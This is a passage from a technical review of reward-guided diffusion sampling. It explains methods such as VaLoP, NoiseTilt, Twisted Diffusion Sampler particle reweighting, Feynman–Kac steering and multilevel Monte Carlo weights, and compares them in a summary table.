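Most of VaLoP's gain from the lookahead came from carrying the gradient back through the step. The HPSv2 score was 0.358 without the lookahead, 0.365 with the lookahead but without carrying the gradient back, and 0.382 with both. On the two-dimensional mixture with a known target, VaLoP's samples came closest to the target among the methods Kim compared. Its guidance still estimates the gradient of the expected reward, so under a strong tilt the guidance term would be wrong even if every network were perfect.

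Some of DPS's error may come from how it applies the gradient, rather than from how it estimates the value. *NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward of the denoised mean as its estimate, but mixes the gradient into each step's random noise instead of adding it to the step's mean. It first transforms the gradient to have the statistics of Gaussian noise, which keeps noisy states close to those the denoiser saw in training. On an aesthetic reward, the method did better with 25 network evaluations than the best earlier method did with 500. The transformation also fixes the typical length of the gradient term, so the size of the original gradient hardly matters and the method does not correspond to any particular temperature.

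### Reweighting with particles

All the corrections so far are meant to improve the guidance term. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) leaves the term biased and compensates by running many guided samples, called particles, and favouring some over others. *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) applies SMC to DPS guidance in its Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS).

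Let p(x_{t−1} | x_t) be the density of an unguided step and q(x_{t−1} | x_t) the density of a guided one. Let h̃_t(x_t) = exp(r(x̂_0(x_t))/β) be the DPS approximation to the exact tilt. With K particles, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw K starting points from Gaussian noise and give each the weight h̃_T(x_T).
2. Resample by drawing K particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Some particles disappear and others now have several copies.
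3. Move every particle by one guided step, drawn from q.
4. Give each particle the new weight
   w = [p(x_{t−1} | x_t)/q(x_{t−1} | x_t)] × [h̃_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/h̃_t(x_t)].
5. Return to item 2 until the particles are clean, then choose one with probability proportional to its final weight.

The first ratio corrects for guidance's effect on the probability of each step. If guidance made a step twice as likely, this ratio halves the particle's weight. The second ratio increases the weight of a particle whose estimated final reward has risen.

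To see why the limit is exact, multiply the weights along one path from noise to a clean sample. Every intermediate h̃_t appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. The product is

[product of all p(x_{t−1} | x_t)/q(x_{t−1} | x_t)] × h̃_0(x_0).

At t = 0, the denoised mean is the sample itself, so h̃_0(x_0) is exactly exp(r(x_0)/β). Multiplying the guided paths' probabilities under q by the weights gives the unguided probabilities times exp(r(x_0)/β). The endpoints of the weighted paths therefore follow the reward-tilted distribution, however inaccurate the intermediate estimates were. *Reverse Diffusion Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) also explains that TDS is exact because no approximation remains at t = 0.

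Wu and colleagues prove that the weighted particles converge to the target as the number of particles K goes to infinity, under regularity conditions on the steps and weights. With K = 1, resampling always selects the only particle, so TDS reduces to DPS. Adding particles moves the output from the DPS distribution toward the target. In their simulations and image tasks, large K gave more accurate results, and even two particles improved on guidance alone.

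Feynman–Kac steering, from *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025), generalizes the weights. At each step, it multiplies a particle's weight by a potential. *SteerX* (2025) states that the product of the potentials along a path must equal the full tilt, exp(r(x_0)/β). One choice of potential is the ratio h̃_{t−1}/h̃_t. With unguided steps, p/q equals 1 and the method needs no reward gradient, but it depends on chance to produce promising particles.

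The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that Feynman–Kac steering improves little on best-of-n sampling when particles are few. With four particles and ImageReward as the reward, Feynman–Kac steering scored 0.743 and best-of-four scored 0.702, a gap within the uncertainty. DAS, which adds reward gradients, scored 0.878. With eight particles, Feynman–Kac steering scored 0.926, best-of-eight 0.896 and DAS 1.052.

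SMC normally needs a stochastic sampler, because a deterministic step has no density to put in the ratio p/q. In *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, Mattar and Freedman (2026) derive weights for particles that follow a deterministic flow by tracking how the flow expands or compresses probability. Their method also combines several models, and in tests on Gaussians it closely matched the correct distributions. On a purely deterministic path, though, the copies that resampling creates would never separate.

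### Why a finite number of particles leaves bias

Suppose 1% of unguided samples are good images with reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and β = 0.1. Good images then make up 99.6% of the target distribution. If we draw K unguided samples, or particles, and choose one by weight, we almost always get a good image when the group contains one. But many groups contain none, and resampling can't add one because it only copies existing particles. The chance of having at least one good image is about 10% with 10 particles and 63% with 100, and reaching 99% takes about 460. Wu and colleagues note that the required number of unguided particles grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target paths and the unguided ones.

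Guidance brings the particles closer to the target, but in high dimension even a small mismatch makes the weights very unequal. A standard measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of particles K when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the worked Gaussian example with a = 1 and β = 1, stochastic DPS has mean 0.63 and variance 0.43, while the target has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. If we weight finished samples by the ratio of the target density to the DPS density, the effective sample size is 94% of K in one dimension. With 64 independent copies of the problem it falls to 2%, so 1,000 particles are equivalent to about 21 equally weighted ones. With 1,000 copies, it is below 10⁻²⁶ of K.

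This calculation may understate how much the weights vary, because the weights that SMC can actually compute are based on whole paths and vary at least as much. On the other hand, resampling during generation spreads the correction over many steps, but it also leaves many final particles that descend from the same ancestor and look alike. Keeping one particle from each of many runs avoids these near-copies, although each run is still biased because K is finite.

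Early resampling may also remove the wrong particles. A particle that would become a dog may receive a low h̃_t because its denoised mean is still a blend of cat and dog, and it may then be removed before its reward becomes visible. Gleich and Schmidler (2026), in *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*, identify this dependence on the denoised mean as a weakness of TDS. They note that Wu and colleagues themselves reported a collapse of the effective sample size on two image datasets.

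### Better weights through multilevel Monte Carlo

Gleich and Schmidler replace h̃_t in the weights with an average over completed samples. They still use ordinary guidance to move the particles, because differentiating through whole simulations is unstable and takes too much memory. To reduce the cost, they use multilevel Monte Carlo. Let f_ℓ be the value of exp(r/β) for a completion at level ℓ, where higher levels use smaller steps. Then

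E[f_L] = E[f_0] + E[f_1 − f_0] + … + E[f_L − f_{L−1}].

The sampler estimates the first term from many coarse completions that take little compute. For each later term, it runs pairs of completions at neighbouring levels with linked randomness. The two results are usually close, so a few pairs are enough to estimate their average difference. An unbiased estimate in the weights would preserve the exact limit, but Gleich and Schmidler accept a small remaining bias to reduce computation.

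They measured success by how often an image had the requested label. This approach beat the strongest training-free baseline by 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 38 on ImageNet. On a task that required combinations of facial attributes, they tried moving the particles with DPS, loss-guided diffusion and TFG, and all three versions beat TDS by 25 to 37 points. Since TDS also moves its particles with DPS, the comparison suggests that scoring the denoised mean does serious harm when used to compute the weights, as it does when used to compute the gradient.

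As in the TFG benchmark, higher label accuracy suggests that the share of samples in the right class is closer to correct, if the classifier is confident. It doesn't show whether the images within that class are as varied as they should be.

On ImageNet, the baselines failed so often that the new method took less time per successful image, despite its extra computation. Where guidance already worked well, the new method improved accuracy but required more computation. Rare labels remain difficult at high noise because a modest number of completions will usually miss them. Reducing the computation needed for each completion lessens this problem but does not remove it.

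### Comparing the corrections

| Correction | Width of each mode | Shares of the modes | Cost | Closest test against a known target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward damping | Correct for a Gaussian of known variance | No correction | Same as uncorrected guidance | Gaussian mixtures |
| LAGS | Wider than DPS, but depends on c and β | Not measured separately | 16% less time than DPS on Stable Diffusion XL | Mixture of 25 Gaussians |
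| Deterministic flow map | Still shrinks exponentially | Not measured | Very few steps, after training the map | Gaussian formulas |
| DOIT | Correct only with unlimited full simulations | Correct only with unlimited full simulations | Slightly above unguided sampling, or about 30 times as much with full simulation | None |
| VaLoP | Closer to the target than DPS in two dimensions | Closer to the target than StitchVM in two dimensions | About half the time of DPS, after training a value network | Mixture of three Gaussians |
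| TDS | Correct as K grows | Correct as K grows | About K times guided sampling | Simulations |
| Multilevel weights | Nearly correct as K grows | Higher label accuracy | K guided samples plus many completions | None |

Except for label accuracy, the image trials mostly measure reward and image quality, which can't show whether a sampler approximates the target better or only tilts more strongly toward the reward. A sampler that is exact in the limit of many particles may also still be inaccurate with a practical number of them. In the 25-Gaussian test, LAGS came closer to the target than DAS, even though DAS reweights its particles and is exact in the limit, while LAGS is not.

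Materials science offers a better model for such tests. Cheng, Blessing and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, trained a diffusion sampler for disordered solids, where the energy of each arrangement of atoms determines its probability. They used SMC to steer the sampler toward a rare event, an atom escaping the cage formed by its neighbours. They then compared the resulting free energy, which measures how likely each stage of the escape is, with a reference from parallel tempering, which runs linked simulations at several temperatures. Parallel tempering doesn't use the learned sampler, so its errors are independent of the guidance. The comparison doesn't show how well SMC corrects guidance in an image model, because the steering starts from a sampler trained on a known energy function rather than from DPS.
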